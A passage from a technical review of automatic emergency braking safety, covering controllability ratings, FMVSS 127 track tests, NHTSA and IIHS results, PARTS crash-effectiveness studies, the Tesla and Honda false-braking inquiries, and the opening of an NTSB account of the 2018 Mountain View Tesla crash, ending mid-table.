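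A rating based on a driver's first encounter with a feature may be wrong a month later. Rating each driver state separately can also make the ASIL too low. If analysts divide driving into enough narrow situations, each becomes rare enough for E1, and even a hazard rated S3 and C3 then gets only ASIL A. Weitzel instead weights the share of drivers who fail by how often each state occurs. For partial braking, the limits are 3 per cent for attentive drivers and 18 per cent for distracted ones. If drivers are distracted 20 per cent of the time, the combined limit is 0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 18 = 6 per cent, which is within C2. If a feature in the following car led its driver to look away half the time, the combined limit would be 10.5 per cent, and the same hazard would move to C3.

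Other researchers propose changing the feature to rely less on a sudden takeover by the driver. Wang and Zhou suggest that collision-avoidance systems should keep checking whether the driver's braking is sufficient after the feature has switched off. Koerten, Abbink and Zgonnikov (2022), in *Haptic Shared Control for Dissipating Phantom Traffic Jams*, tested a pedal that lets the driver and the automation control speed together, to keep the driver involved. In a simulator study with 24 people, it smoothed traffic better than manual driving but less well than full automation. They suggest that it avoids the safety risks of handing control back to a driver.

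In the University of York doctoral thesis *Conceptualising automated driving shared control hazard causes*, Monkhouse (2022) argues that when driver and car share the task, engineers can no longer treat the driver as the one who corrects the car's errors, as they traditionally have. Monkhouse's method divides driving into "behavioural competencies", from planning a route to controlling the pedals, and records whether the driver or the feature is responsible for each. The resulting model is the control structure for an STPA of how sharing control could lead the driver or the feature to give an unsafe command. A safety case pattern then organises the evidence.

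For the stopped car, such an analysis would list watching for obstacles that the detector has missed as a separate task for the driver. The analyst would then have to ask how the driver would know that the detector has missed the obstacle, and whether enough time remains to act. A single C rating obscures both questions. Monkhouse applied the method to features ranging from driver assistance to high automation, and worked with engineers from the company Oxbotica on the high-automation case. Monkhouse describes the method as a proof of concept that still needs trials in product development. It can show where a design depends on the driver, but engineers still need experiments to find out how many drivers will respond in time, ideally with people who have already used the feature for several weeks.

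## Track tests and the performance rules built on them

In a track test, testers drive a production car toward a dummy vehicle or pedestrian and record whether the car stops before touching it. They follow a fixed script, so the result depends on the car rather than on how quickly somebody notices a problem, as it does in the experiments with drivers. Anyone with the same dummy and a similar track can repeat the test, which is why regulators and consumer groups use it.

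In May 2024, the US made such tests law in Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standard (FMVSS) No. 127. The standard will require AEB on new cars, vans and pickups of up to 4,536 kg (10,000 pounds), currently starting in September 2029. NHTSA expects it to save at least 362 lives a year, at an annual cost of about $354 million.

### One run at a stopped car

eCFR's *Standard No. 127; Automatic emergency braking systems for light vehicles*, from the online edition of US federal regulations, sets out each run step by step. For a stopped vehicle, the target is a soft dummy built to look like a real car to cameras and radar. At 80 km/h, the controlled part of the run begins 111 metres away, five seconds before impact. From there, testers keep the speed within 1.6 km/h of the target and stay within 0.3 metres of a straight line. When the collision warning sounds, they release the accelerator within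 half a second and do nothing more. The run ends when the car stops or touches the dummy.

In a second version, a machine presses the brake pedal one second after the warning, just hard enough to slow the car at 0.4 g (3.9 m/s²), like a driver who reacts but brakes too gently. If the warning comes three seconds before impact at 100 km/h, the car has 56 metres left when the machine brakes. Stopping at 0.4 g would take 98 metres, so AEB has to raise the deceleration to at least 6.9 m/s² to stop in time.

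Testers may also leave adaptive cruise control on, at any setting. The car must still avoid the dummy vehicle, but it doesn't have to warn the driver.

Pedestrian tests use adult and child mannequins whose legs move to imitate walking. Overlap is the point across the car's front where it would hit the mannequin if the car did not brake, given as a percentage of the car's width. At 50 per cent the mannequin is in front of the middle of the car, and at 25 per cent it is halfway between the middle and one side, which gives the system less time if the mannequin is entering from that side. Daylight means at least 2,000 lux and darkness at most 0.2 lux. Testers run the dark tests once with dipped headlights and once with main beams.

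| Scenario | Car's speed (km/h) | Light |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped vehicle | 10–80; 70–100 with driver braking | Day |
| Vehicle moving at 20 km/h | 40–80; 70–100 with driver braking | Day |
| Vehicle 12–40 m ahead brakes at 0.3–0.5 g | 50 or 80, with and without driver braking | Day |
| Adult crosses from the right, 25% overlap | 10–60 | Day |
| Adult crosses from the right, 50% overlap | 10–60 | Day and dark |
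| Adult runs across from the left, 50% overlap | 10–60 | Day |
| Child steps out from behind parked cars, 50% overlap | 10–50 | Day |
| Adult stands in the car's path, 25% overlap | 10–55 | Day and dark |
| Adult walks ahead in the same direction, 25% overlap | 10–65 | Day and dark |

In every scenario, the car must avoid contact. The child scenario most clearly shows how short the warning can be. When the parked cars are as close to the car's path as the procedure allows, the child comes into view about 1.6 seconds before reaching the middle of that path. A car travelling at 50 km/h covers 22 metres in this time and needs almost 11 metres to stop when braking at 9 m/s². That leaves about 0.8 seconds to recognise the child and build up brake pressure, during which a detector running ten times a second processes about eight frames.

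The standard does not set a number of runs and allows no failed runs, and NHTSA may choose any speed within the range. A car that touches the dummy in one run in 50 would have an 18 per cent chance of touching it at least once in ten runs. Carmakers therefore need a system that works at speeds well above the test range, or one that almost never fails a run.

AEB must also work at speeds above those in the table, up to 145 km/h for vehicles and 73 km/h for pedestrians, but at those speeds the car only has to brake, not avoid the collision. The highest speed at which AEB has to prevent a crash with a vehicle ahead by itself is 80 km/h (50 mph). According to NHTSA, about 68 per cent of the fatal rear-end crashes in 2019 in which a light vehicle struck the one ahead happened on roads with limits above that speed.

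### A steel plate and a gap between parked cars

Two further tests check that the car does not brake when there is no hazard. In one, it drives at 80 km/h over a steel plate 2.4 metres wide and 3.7 metres long, like those road crews lay over trenches. The plate is harmless, but its metal can reflect radar. In the other, the car passes at the same speed between two parked vehicles 4.5 metres apart. Testers repeat both with the driver braking lightly, because AEB might wrongly add to the driver's braking force.

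The car passes if automatic braking adds less than 0.25 g, or about 2.5 m/s², at its peak. It can therefore brake noticeably and still pass. For example, braking at 2.4 m/s² for one second would slow it by almost 9 km/h. The false braking in the simulator study by Paula and colleagues was about twice as hard.

The false-braking tests cover only one plate and one gap between two parked vehicles, so many likely causes of false braking are absent from the track. The test conditions in the eCFR rule out overhead signs, bridges and gantries, and nothing except the two parked vehicles may stand within 7.4 metres of the car's path. ISO's example of false braking, in which AEB mistakes a road sign for a vehicle, could not occur in these tests.

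The test conditions also exclude known causes of missed or late braking. Testers don't drive towards a low sun, in rain or in fog, and the track must be dry, with enough grip for a deceleration of about 10 m/s². In Zimmermann and colleagues' crash replays, AEB failed most often because the road was more slippery than the system assumed. Still, the dry-weather tests cover most of the problem they target, since 72 per cent of the fatal rear-end crashes in 2019 happened in clear weather.

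### Other rules and consumer tests

UN Regulation No. 152, which the European Union applies to new cars, is less strict than FMVSS 127 at high speed. It requires a car to avoid a stationary vehicle at up to about 40 km/h. Between about 40 and 60 km/h, the car only has to slow down, and from 60 km/h it may still hit the target at 35 km/h. FMVSS 127 requires the car to stop from 80 km/h, which takes four times the braking distance of a stop from 40 km/h. The UN pedestrian tests take place in daylight. The UN regulation also lets drivers switch the system off, while FMVSS 127 bans an off switch except in police vehicles, although AEB may switch off in modes such as towing.

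Consumer programmes rate cars instead of approving or rejecting them, so they can reward partial success. Euro NCAP, the European programme, gives some credit to cars that slow down before contact. Its targets include cyclists and motorcyclists, which FMVSS 127 omits. IIHS's *Automakers meet final goal of automatic braking commitment* (2026) describes a vehicle test introduced in 2024. The test is run at 50 to 70 km/h, faster than the old one, and adds a motorcycle and a semitrailer to the usual car target. IIHS also tests pedestrian braking at night.

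These extra targets matter because a detector that recognises the back of a car may not recognise a narrow motorcycle or the high, flat back of a trailer. A carmaker can adjust its system to one standard dummy and pass FMVSS 127 without showing that the system detects motorcycles or trailers.

IIHS (2026) tested cargo vans and heavy-duty pickups for the first time in October, and marginal and poor ratings were common. The Mercedes-Benz Sprinter 2500 earned a good rating for avoiding vehicles, and the Chevrolet BrightDrop 400 and Rivian RCV-Delivery 500 earned good ratings for avoiding pedestrians. IIHS takes these ratings as evidence that other manufacturers could do as well. However, none of the three was a top performer in both tests, so the results support this conclusion for each test separately but not yet for both in the same vehicle.

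### How six cars performed

In 2023, NHTSA ran the tests it was proposing on six new models, including a Toyota Corolla and a Ford F-150 Lightning. Their results differed most in the pedestrian tests run in the dark. The table shows how many cars avoided the adult mannequin at the highest speed in the standard.

| Pedestrian | Speed | Daylight | Dipped headlights | Main beams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
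| Crossing from the right, 50% overlap | 60 km/h | 6 of 6 | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Standing in the path | 55 km/h | 6 of 6 | 3 of 6 | 6 of 6 |
| Walking ahead | 65 km/h | 4 of 6 | 1 of 6 | 4 of 6 |

With dipped headlights, one car hit the pedestrian walking ahead at every test speed, and two others avoided contact only up to 40 km/h. Dipped beams don't reach as far as main beams, so a camera may detect the pedestrian too late. This hardest test is also one of the most relevant, because drivers have to dip their headlights when other traffic is near and 77 per cent of US pedestrian deaths occur in the dark.

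One of the six cars avoided the mannequin at every tested speed in every scenario, which shows that production hardware could already do this. The highest speed at which a car avoided the mannequin does not guarantee success at all lower speeds. NHTSA notes that some cars hit the mannequin at 10 km/h but avoided it at much higher speeds.

The vehicle test results were less orderly. The Corolla avoided the stationary dummy at every speed up to 80 km/h, but it hit the dummy in three of five runs when the dummy braked ahead of it from 80 km/h. The BMW iX never hit the braking dummy. At 50 km/h, it stopped in time for the stationary dummy in four of five runs, but in the other it barely slowed and hit the dummy at 49.4 km/h. It also hit the stationary dummy in one of five runs at 10 km/h, and it had one collision in five runs at 50 km/h in darkness. A good result in one scenario is therefore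 weak evidence of how a car will perform in another, even a similar one.

The BMW performed perfectly on most approaches but failed almost completely on one, in daylight at 50 km/h. The failure resembles the clustered misses that make a detector's average error rate misleading. Czarnecki and Kuwajima put an impact at 50 km/h in their most severe class. Testers observe only the car's movement, so they cannot tell from this run why it failed.

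Five repeats are also too few to find such a failure reliably, because a car that fails one run in five has a 33 per cent chance of passing five in a row. Small differences between settings are just as uncertain. NHTSA found that electric cars did slightly better with their strongest regenerative braking, in which the motor slows the car, but the BMW's results were two collisions in ten runs at the weakest setting and none in ten at the strongest.

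A count of contacts also doesn't show how much the cars slowed before impact. One of the other cars hit the stopped dummy in all three of its runs at 70 km/h, but braking had cut its speed to 21 to 22 km/h and removed about 90 per cent of its kinetic energy. FMVSS 127 counts this as a failure, the same as the BMW's impact at 49.4 km/h, although the two impacts would affect people in a real crash very differently.

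Darkness made little difference in the vehicle tests, which may be why the standard requires them only in daylight. At least five of the six cars hit the dummy vehicle at least once. NHTSA nevertheless concluded in 2024 that its requirements were practicable, and that most cars would need only new software while about 5 per cent would need an additional radar.

### Having AEB and meeting the standard

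By then, most new cars already had AEB because of a voluntary commitment. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised NHTSA and IIHS that they would fit it to at least 95 per cent of their light vehicles. On 2 December 2026, IIHS reported that they had met the final target, which covered vehicles of up to 10,000 pounds. Stellantis was the last to meet it, fitting AEB to all the vehicles between 8,501 and 10,000 pounds that it built in the year to August 2026.

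The commitment requires much less than FMVSS 127. AEB is tested at 12 and 25 mph (19 and 40 km/h) and has to slow the car by 10 mph in one test or by 5 mph in both. A car that approaches the target at 25 mph and hits it at 15 mph therefore qualifies. The commitment doesn't require AEB to detect pedestrians.

| Level reached | What the car must do |
|---|---|
| Voluntary commitment | Slow by 10 mph in one test, or by 5 mph in both, from 12 and 25 mph |
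| UN Regulation No. 152 | Avoid a stopped vehicle up to about 40 km/h and slow down from up to 60 km/h |
| FMVSS 127 | Avoid a stopped vehicle up to 80 km/h, or 100 km/h if the driver also brakes |

According to NHTSA, about 90 per cent of the light vehicles built in 2022 had AEB, but only about 65 per cent met the vehicle tests in its consumer programme, the New Car Assessment Program. Those tests were also easier than the new standard, FMVSS 127, so nearly every car could have AEB while few would pass the standard. The gap between having AEB and performing well can be wide, as many of the heavy vans and pickups did badly in IIHS's tests in the same year that their makers completed the commitment.

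Ratings were supposed to encourage improvement before the law takes effect. NHTSA had planned to add pedestrian braking to its consumer programme from model year 2026, but postponed this by a year (NHTSA, 2025).

### The proposal to wait until 2031

On 24 November 2026, NHTSA proposed moving the main deadline for FMVSS 127 from 1 September 2029 to 1 September 2031. Small manufacturers would have until September 2032. The title of NHTSA's announcement, *Trump's Transportation Department Extends Automatic Emergency Braking Mandate by Two Years*, is misleading because the change is only a proposal. The public can comment for 60 days after the proposal appears in the Federal Register, and the 2029 date stands unless NHTSA adopts a final rule.

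NHTSA bases the delay on preliminary tests in which 2025 models had trouble "consistently avoiding contact" at high speed and in low light. The announcement gives no figures for how many cars failed or by how much. The finding is believable because the 2023 tests showed the same two weaknesses. AB Dynamics' *What does the upcoming FMVSS 127 AEB protocol mean for automotive testing?* also describes the night pedestrian tests as the harder part, and notes that some current vehicles come close to meeting the standard. AB Dynamics sells test equipment and has run these tests for clients, so it knows the results but also gains from a demanding standard.

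In their comments on the original proposal, carmakers had asked for up to eight years to comply. They argued that many cars lacked the necessary hardware and that a short deadline would force expensive redesigns outside the normal product cycle. They and several suppliers also wanted NHTSA to follow the UN regulation more closely. Companies on both sides of the debate over banning any contact had a commercial interest in the outcome. The suppliers ZF, Aptiv and Hyundai MOBIS called the ban impracticable, and its opponents generally preferred a rule that would let cars pass at least some tests by slowing down before impact. Adasky and Luminar, which developed thermal cameras and lidar, replied that existing technology could avoid contact.

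NHTSA kept the ban but gave carmakers five years to comply. In November 2024, it made minor corrections and rejected the other changes petitioners had requested. A court challenge followed and is on hold, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the US law firm Nelson Mullins. In March 2026, the Department of Transportation told the court that it was preparing a two-year extension to give carmakers more time for the "challenging aspects of the standard".

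Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety's *Statement on NHTSA Decision to Extend Compliance Deadline for AEB Rule* (2026) calls the delay unnecessary and dangerous. The group, an alliance of consumer, medical and safety organisations and insurers, points out that carmakers already had more than five years and 90 per cent of new cars have some form of AEB. The group also finds it odd that the department is speeding up approval of driverless cars, which depend on automatic braking, while giving ordinary cars longer.

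The 90 per cent figure is weak evidence because it counts all cars that have AEB, however well it performs. The comparison with driverless cars is better evidence, but it shows only that good automatic braking is possible, not that every carmaker can supply it at small-car prices. The group's strongest support comes from NHTSA's own tests, in which one of six ordinary models avoided the pedestrian every time in 2023. If each year of compliance saves 362 lives, however, a two-year delay would mean more than 700 additional deaths, though the true figure would be lower to the extent that carmakers meet the standard early.

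A longer deadline is easier to defend if NHTSA uses the time to fill gaps in the present tests. For example, FMVSS 127 already requires AEB to monitor itself continuously and light a warning if a fault or a blocked sensor prevents it from meeting the standard, and the proposal would add a procedure for checking that the car does this. This would cover a broken radar or a dirty camera, but not a working detector that fails to recognise a pedestrian in dark clothing.

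NHTSA is also asking for data on false braking and the risks of unexpected braking. These data matter because a carmaker could pass more of the night tests by letting AEB act on weaker evidence, which would also cause more false braking. The two track tests would reveal little of that increase, because twenty runs at the plate or the gap cover about 2 kilometres of controlled driving. The worked example based on ISO 21448 required 6 million kilometres without false braking. Only carmakers with records from cars on the road can supply data on that scale.

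## Crash statistics and complaints from cars on the road

Police crash reports show how often cars with AEB hit the vehicle ahead in ordinary traffic with ordinary drivers, whereas track tests use a dry surface and a standard dummy. The reports contain very little about false braking because most of it ends without a crash, so the main public evidence on that problem comes from owner complaints to NHTSA.

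### Estimating crashes that did not happen

Crashes that AEB prevents don't appear in police reports, so researchers have to infer them by comparing cars with and without the feature. The comparison is fair only if both groups had similar opportunities to crash. Distance driven would be a natural measure of opportunity, but researchers seldom know it for individual cars.

The usual solution, called quasi-induced exposure, is to count a second type of crash that the feature should not affect. For AEB, this control crash is being struck from behind. A car that spends twice as long in traffic should be struck about twice as often, whether or not it has AEB. The estimate is then:

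effectiveness = 1 − (striking ÷ struck, with AEB) / (striking ÷ struck, without AEB)

The largest study of this kind is *A Study on Real-world Effectiveness of Model Year 2015–2023 Advanced Driver Assistance* (2025) by the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS), a joint venture of NHTSA and carmakers run by the non-profit MITRE Corporation. Nine carmakers supplied equipment records for 98 million vehicles, and MITRE matched the records with 21.2 million police-reported crashes in 16 states.

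| | Struck the vehicle ahead | Struck from behind | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AEB | 115,248 | 364,432 | 0.316 |
| Without AEB | 467,649 | 618,350 | 0.756 |

Dividing the two ratios gives 0.42, a reduction of 58 per cent. PARTS reports 49 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 48 to 50. The lower figure comes from a regression model that allows for other differences between the groups, such as driver age, weather, and vehicle type and age. Cars with AEB tend to be newer, and newer cars have fewer crashes for other reasons too.

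The narrow interval accounts only for chance, and several assumptions could shift the estimate by more than one percentage point. Nearly all recent models have AEB, which leaves few new cars without it for comparison. For model years from 2020, PARTS therefore assumes that the general trend towards fewer crashes from 2015 to 2019 continued, and subtracts it. The records show whether a car left the factory with AEB, but not whether the driver had it switched on or whether it braked. Every car with AEB also had a collision warning, so the 49 per cent is the combined effect of both. The method also counts a crash as prevented if AEB reduces it from a serious collision to a bump that nobody reports to the police.

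### Rear-end crashes and pedestrians

AEB reduced front-to-rear crashes by 46 per cent in cars from model years 2015 to 2017 and by 52 per cent in those from 2021 to 2023. Of every 100 crashes that would have happened without AEB, 54 still happened with the older systems and 48 with the newer ones, a further drop of 11 per cent. That drop depends on PARTS's assumption about new cars, which affects every car in the later group.

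The benefit was smaller in the dark, in bad weather, on bends, at junctions and on roads with low speed limits. It was also smaller for heavy vehicles, and when the vehicle ahead was a motorcycle, bus or lorry. The smaller benefit with these vehicles ahead supports the concern about tests that use only a dummy car. Models that failed the braking tests in NHTSA's consumer programme also did worse on the road, so track results carry over to some extent. But models without test results did better than average, which makes the comparison hard to interpret.

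PARTS found a reduction of only 9 per cent, with an interval of 3 to 14 per cent, in frontal crashes involving pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles. The raw counts, calculated as above, suggest a reduction of 26 per cent. The regression removes about two thirds of this apparent benefit, and a modest error in its assumptions could considerably change the remaining 9 per cent.

Nine per cent seems low compared with NHTSA's track tests, in which all six cars, driving at 60 km/h in daylight, avoided hitting a pedestrian crossing the road. Those cars were 2023 models, while the crash data go back to 2015. The crash data also include cyclists and wheelchair users, whom some of the systems may not have been designed to detect. PARTS counted only crashes with at least a possible injury, so a car that brakes from 50 to 20 km/h and still hurts someone counts the same as one that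 does not brake. The study found no sign that darkness changed the result, but with 4,168 crashes among equipped cars, it could easily have missed such an effect.

### Injuries, mileage and slippery roads

Later in 2025, PARTS's *Real-world Effectiveness of Advanced Driver Assistance Systems on Injury Crashes* sorted the same crashes by the worst injury to anyone involved.

| Crashes included | Reduction in front-to-rear crashes | Reduction in frontal crashes with pedestrians and others |
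|---|---|---|
| All severities | 49.1% | 8.5% (possible injury or worse) |
| Moderate or worse injury | 55.3% | 7.9% |
| Fatal or serious injury | 41.8% | 10.0% |

The reductions are larger for moderate injuries but smaller for fatal and serious ones, where the interval runs from 36 to 47 per cent. This is unexpected, because a system that slows a car without stopping it makes crashes less severe and should reduce the worst crashes most. High speeds may be the reason, since most fatal rear-end crashes happen on fast roads, but this is uncertain because across all crashes AEB did worse where speed limits were low. The differences in the pedestrian column are too small to interpret, given the wide intervals.

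PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance System Crash Rate Assessment Using Vehicle-Specific Mileage Data* (2025) used distance driven instead of control crashes to compare crash rates. Carmakers supplied odometer readings, taken at service visits or sent by the cars themselves, for 8.6 million vehicles. Cars with AEB struck the vehicle ahead once every 10.9 million miles, and cars without it once every 4.5 million. After adjustment, the reduction in the crash rate was 50 per cent, compared with 48 per cent when PARTS applied the control-crash method to the same cars. The agreement supports using control crashes as a substitute for mileage, but it does not rule out errors that both methods share, such as those from differences between the drivers of the two groups of cars.

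PARTS's *Advanced Driver Assistance Systems* (August 2026) examined 495,253 vehicles that had struck the one ahead and compared the share equipped with AEB across different conditions. An unusually high share suggests that AEB prevents fewer crashes in those conditions. The share was high on ice, snow, and mud or gravel, on bends, and among older drivers. It was similar on wet and dry roads.

The results for ice and snow, though not for rain, agree with the role of slippery roads in Zimmermann and colleagues' crash replays. However, few of the remaining crashes in these states happened on winter surfaces, as about 98 per cent were on dry or wet roads. As PARTS points out, winter conditions could be impairing the sensors as well as the tyres' grip, and the study shows associations, not causes.

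PARTS had earlier estimated a reduction of 52.3 per cent for drivers under 25 and 35.3 per cent for those aged 75 and over. Automatic braking should help drivers of all ages about equally, so part of the benefit may come from drivers responding to the warning, which younger people may do faster, or older drivers may have crashes that AEB handles less well.

### Little evidence on adaptive cruise control alone

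None of these PARTS studies measures the effect of adaptive cruise control. Drivers switch it on for only part of a journey, and neither the factory equipment list nor the crash data show whether it was on at the time of a crash. Cars also tend to have several assistance features at once. By model year 2023, 10 of the 14 features that PARTS tracks were on more than half of new vehicles, according to Business Wire. Some of the benefit attributed to AEB could therefore come from other features, including speed control that kept a longer gap to the vehicle ahead.

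PARTS cites a 2024 study by Jessica Cicchino that includes adaptive cruise control, but the study uses average mileage for each category of car instead of readings from individual vehicles. PARTS suggests recording the distance driven with each feature switched on. Until researchers have such data, evidence on adaptive cruise control alone remains limited, and they cannot weigh the small increase in speed that IIHS measured against the crashes that the feature prevents.

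### What rear-end statistics reveal about false braking

The control crash for AEB, being struck from behind, is also the crash that false braking is most likely to cause. If false braking led to more of these crashes among cars with AEB, the method would count the extra crashes as a sign that those cars spent more time in traffic, and would overstate AEB's benefit. With 6 per cent more such crashes, a true reduction of 50 per cent would appear as 53 per cent.

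The mileage study can test this because it does not use a control crash. PARTS found that vehicles with AEB were struck from behind 6 per cent less often per mile, with an interval of 1 to 10 per cent. A second analysis, which treated each vehicle separately, gave a wider interval, from 14 per cent less often to 3 per cent more often.

At the unfavourable end of that range, a 3 per cent increase would mean about one additional crash from behind every 88 million miles, while AEB prevented a crash into the vehicle ahead about every 11 million miles, or eight times as often. On average, then, these systems easily achieve a positive risk balance for rear-end crashes, at least by number of crashes. The result is a net effect, however. If drivers of cars with AEB are less likely to be struck for some other reason, this could hide crashes that false braking caused.

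An average can also hide a problem in one model. The mileage study pooled two models from each of nine carmakers, and PARTS publishes no results by make. It requires at least three carmakers in each vehicle category so that nobody can identify any one of them. NHTSA's overview, *Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety*, explains that the US Department of Transportation pays for the work but that all partners, including the carmakers, must agree on decisions. Tesla was not among the nine carmakers but has since contributed data.

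### The Tesla and Honda inquiries

NHTSA's Office of Defects Investigation is responsible for finding faults in particular vehicle models. It usually opens a preliminary evaluation after a series of complaints, and may upgrade this to an engineering analysis, a more detailed inquiry that can lead to a recall. In February 2022, it opened two preliminary evaluations into false braking within a week of each other.

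The first concerned the Tesla Model 3 and Model Y. According to NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2022), owners had sent 354 complaints in nine months, and some reported that the car braked repeatedly during a single drive. The closing document, NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026), specifies that the complaints were about adaptive cruise control, including its use within Tesla's Autopilot and Full Self-Driving features, not AEB. At highway speed, the car typically lost 10 to 20 mph within one to three seconds. Many drivers mentioned sunshine and shadows on the road. Drivers usually pressed the accelerator to override the braking, and the cars neither stopped completely nor left their lane.

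Some of the data were consistent with Tesla's switch in mid-2021 from radar and cameras to cameras alone. Tesla released software updates aimed at the problem in February and March 2022. Reports fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. NHTSA closed the inquiry on 29 June 2026 without requiring action, citing "a low demonstrated hazard to drivers". It added that closing the inquiry was not a finding that no safety defect exists.

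The second inquiry concerned AEB in the Honda CR-V and Accord. NHTSA's *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2022) lists 278 complaints, six of which alleged a collision with minor injuries. In April 2024, NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis and added newer models. By then, according to its *Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking* (2024), complaints had risen to 1,294, of which 31 alleged a crash and 50 an injury. Including reports from Honda and other sources, NHTSA counted 47 crashes and 93 incidents with injuries.

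In January 2025, NHTSA upgraded a similar case covering the Honda Insight and Passport, based on 106 complaints and 475 reports from all sources (*Inadvertent Automatic Emergency Braking*, 2025). Three of the reports involved an alleged crash. The document lists three injury incidents in its table but two in its text.

In both cases, Honda replied that some customers might not have understood the system and its limits. But many owners reported that dealers could not reproduce the braking or told them it was normal. Both Honda inquiries appear to still be open. The table compares the latest published counts. For the larger Honda inquiry, it uses a rounded 3 million vehicles, based on CBT News' *NHTSA investigates over 3 million Honda vehicles after 47 crashes reported*.

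| | Tesla Model 3 and Y | Honda CR-V and Accord | Honda Insight and Passport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature | Adaptive cruise control | AEB | AEB |
| Vehicles | 695,000 | About 3 million | 295,125 |
| Complaints to NHTSA | 1,182 | 1,294 | 106 |
| Complaints per 100,000 vehicles | 170 | About 43 | 36 |
| Crashes, all sources | 0 | 47 | 3 |
| Incidents with injuries, all sources | 0 | 93 | 2 or 3 |
| Latest known step | Closed, June 2026 | Upgraded, April 2024 | Upgraded, January 2025 |

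### Why complaint counts are not rates

Tesla owners complained about four times as often per vehicle as CR-V and Accord owners, yet only the Honda cases include crashes. The number of complaints is therefore a poor measure of danger, and it is also a poor measure of how often cars brake unnecessarily, because it depends on whether owners decide to write to NHTSA. According to NHTSA, complaints about Tesla coincided with a recall, the opening of the inquiry and media coverage, but none of these events made the cars brake more often.

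Most drivers who report a problem do not report it to the government. Tesla received 25,731 reports, about 22 for each complaint to NHTSA. If each of the 695,000 cars covered 80,000 kilometres over the period, there was roughly one complaint to NHTSA every 47 million kilometres and one report to Tesla every 2.2 million. Under a limit of one event every 2 million kilometres, as in the earlier example of a human benchmark, the rate of complaints to NHTSA would pass comfortably and the rate of reports to Tesla only just. Neither rate includes events that nobody reported, and one report may describe many events.

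The calculation also divides the number of reports by the total distance driven, although the fault could occur only while adaptive cruise control was on. If drivers used it for a quarter of that distance, the rate during use would be four times as high.

Complaints can also overstate a problem. Owners cannot always see what the car responded to, so some will report braking that was justified. Others report the same car several times. Totals also differ between official documents. For the day the Tesla inquiry opened, the opening document gives 354 complaints and the closing document gives 314. For the first Honda inquiry, the closing summary in *Honda Preliminary Evaluation PE22003* gives 40 crashes and 84 injury incidents, fewer than the upgrade document gives, perhaps because the summary covers fewer model years.

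Calculating the actual rate of false braking requires data from the cars. NHTSA asked Honda for the speed before and after each stored braking event, how long and how hard the car braked, and whether AEB or another system gave the command. It also asked for any requirement Honda had set for the false-positive rate. Honda withheld the answers from the public version of its reply as confidential business information, so outsiders cannot tell whether these cars brake falsely more often than Honda intended, or whether Honda set a limit.

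### Why NHTSA treated similar behaviour differently

In both the Tesla and the Honda cases, cars braked with nothing in the way. NHTSA closed the Tesla case because the gap to the vehicle behind did not shrink enough to cause a collision.

The amount of speed the car in front loses strongly affects whether the driver behind hits it. If the driver behind brakes just as hard but starts later, the gap shrinks by the speed lost multiplied by the delay. When the car in front loses 15 mph (6.7 m/s), the middle of the range in the Tesla complaints, and the driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds, the gap shrinks by about 10 metres. At 70 mph, a driver following only one second behind has 31 metres. If the car in front instead brakes to a complete stop, the same driver needs 47 metres and hits it. The Honda documents give no typical loss of speed, but the first mentions "large speed changes" in some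 of the incidents.

The difference in crashes is unlikely to be due to chance. About 2.4 per cent of the complaints about the CR-V and Accord alleged a crash. At that rate, about 28 of the 1,182 Tesla complaints would have alleged one, but none did. People who have crashed are also more likely to complain than people who were only frightened, which makes the lack of reported crashes more convincing. It still doesn't prove that there were no crashes, because a driver whose car is hit from behind may never connect the crash with the cruise control.

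NHTSA also had reason to expect fewer incidents with Teslas, because Tesla had changed the software and reports had almost stopped. The Honda documents mention no comparable fix, but NHTSA may still close the Honda cases without a recall. An upgrade means only that it wants to know more about how often the braking occurs and how dangerous it is.

### Hard braking on paper and on the road

The guide-word analysis predicted that false braking would lead to rear-end collisions, and NHTSA cited the same danger when it opened the Honda inquiry. The Tesla record suggests a milder hazard than the published ratings do, which are ASIL B for unintended deceleration on a motorway and ASIL C for maximum braking after a false detection. However, losing 15 mph in two seconds requires an average deceleration of 3.4 m/s², more than the 2.5 m/s² that FMVSS 127 allows in its false-braking tests.

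The ratings differ from the record partly because a label such as "unintended deceleration" covers both a brief loss of speed and an emergency stop. Czarnecki and Kuwajima's limits on the size and duration of deceleration distinguish the two better. An analyst could set a limit for each combination of speed and following distance, then rate only the braking that exceeds it.

Complaints are not enough to determine the controllability rating. If 2.4 per cent of false braking events led to a crash and another vehicle was always close behind, 97.6 per cent of following drivers avoided a crash, which corresponds to C2. If a vehicle was close behind in only one event in five, the same crash rate would mean that 12 per cent of following drivers failed to avoid a crash, which corresponds to C3. But drivers who crash are more likely to complain, so the true crash rate is probably well below 2.4 per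 cent. Weitzel's airfield tests are better evidence, despite their small size.

The Honda counts also point to injuries without a crash, which the guide-word table leaves out. NHTSA recorded 93 incidents with injuries but only 47 crashes, so at least 46 of the injury incidents were reported without a crash. Sharma and colleagues had allowed for such injuries in their STPA of AEB. Analysts who consider only the vehicle behind would rate false braking on an empty road as harmless, although it can injure the people in the car.

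## What crash and recall investigations found

Complaints show that cars brake for no visible reason, but they rarely reveal the cause. After a serious crash, investigators can read the car's recordings and question its maker, and sometimes they can trace an error from the sensor to the collision. In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates selected crashes, determines their probable cause and makes recommendations, but NHTSA has the power to order recalls.

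### Mountain View: accelerating towards a barrier

NTSB's *Collision Between a Sport Utility Vehicle Operating With Partial Driving Automation* describes a crash on US Highway 101 in Mountain View, California, on the morning of 23 March 2018. A Tesla Model X was driving south using Autopilot, Tesla's combination of adaptive cruise control and automatic steering. It steered into the gore, a wedge of road between the through lanes and a far-left exit lane for another highway, where no one is supposed to drive. The crash attenuator at the end of the gore, a cushion that protects cars from a concrete barrier, had been damaged in an earlier crash. The Tesla hit the attenuator, and the driver died.

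NTSB recovered this sequence from the car's data:

| Time before impact | What the car did |
|---|---|
| 8 s | Followed another vehicle at about 65 mph |
| 7 s | Began to steer left, still following |
| 4 s | No longer followed a vehicle |
| 3 s to impact | Accelerated from 62 to 71 mph, towards its set speed of 75 mph |

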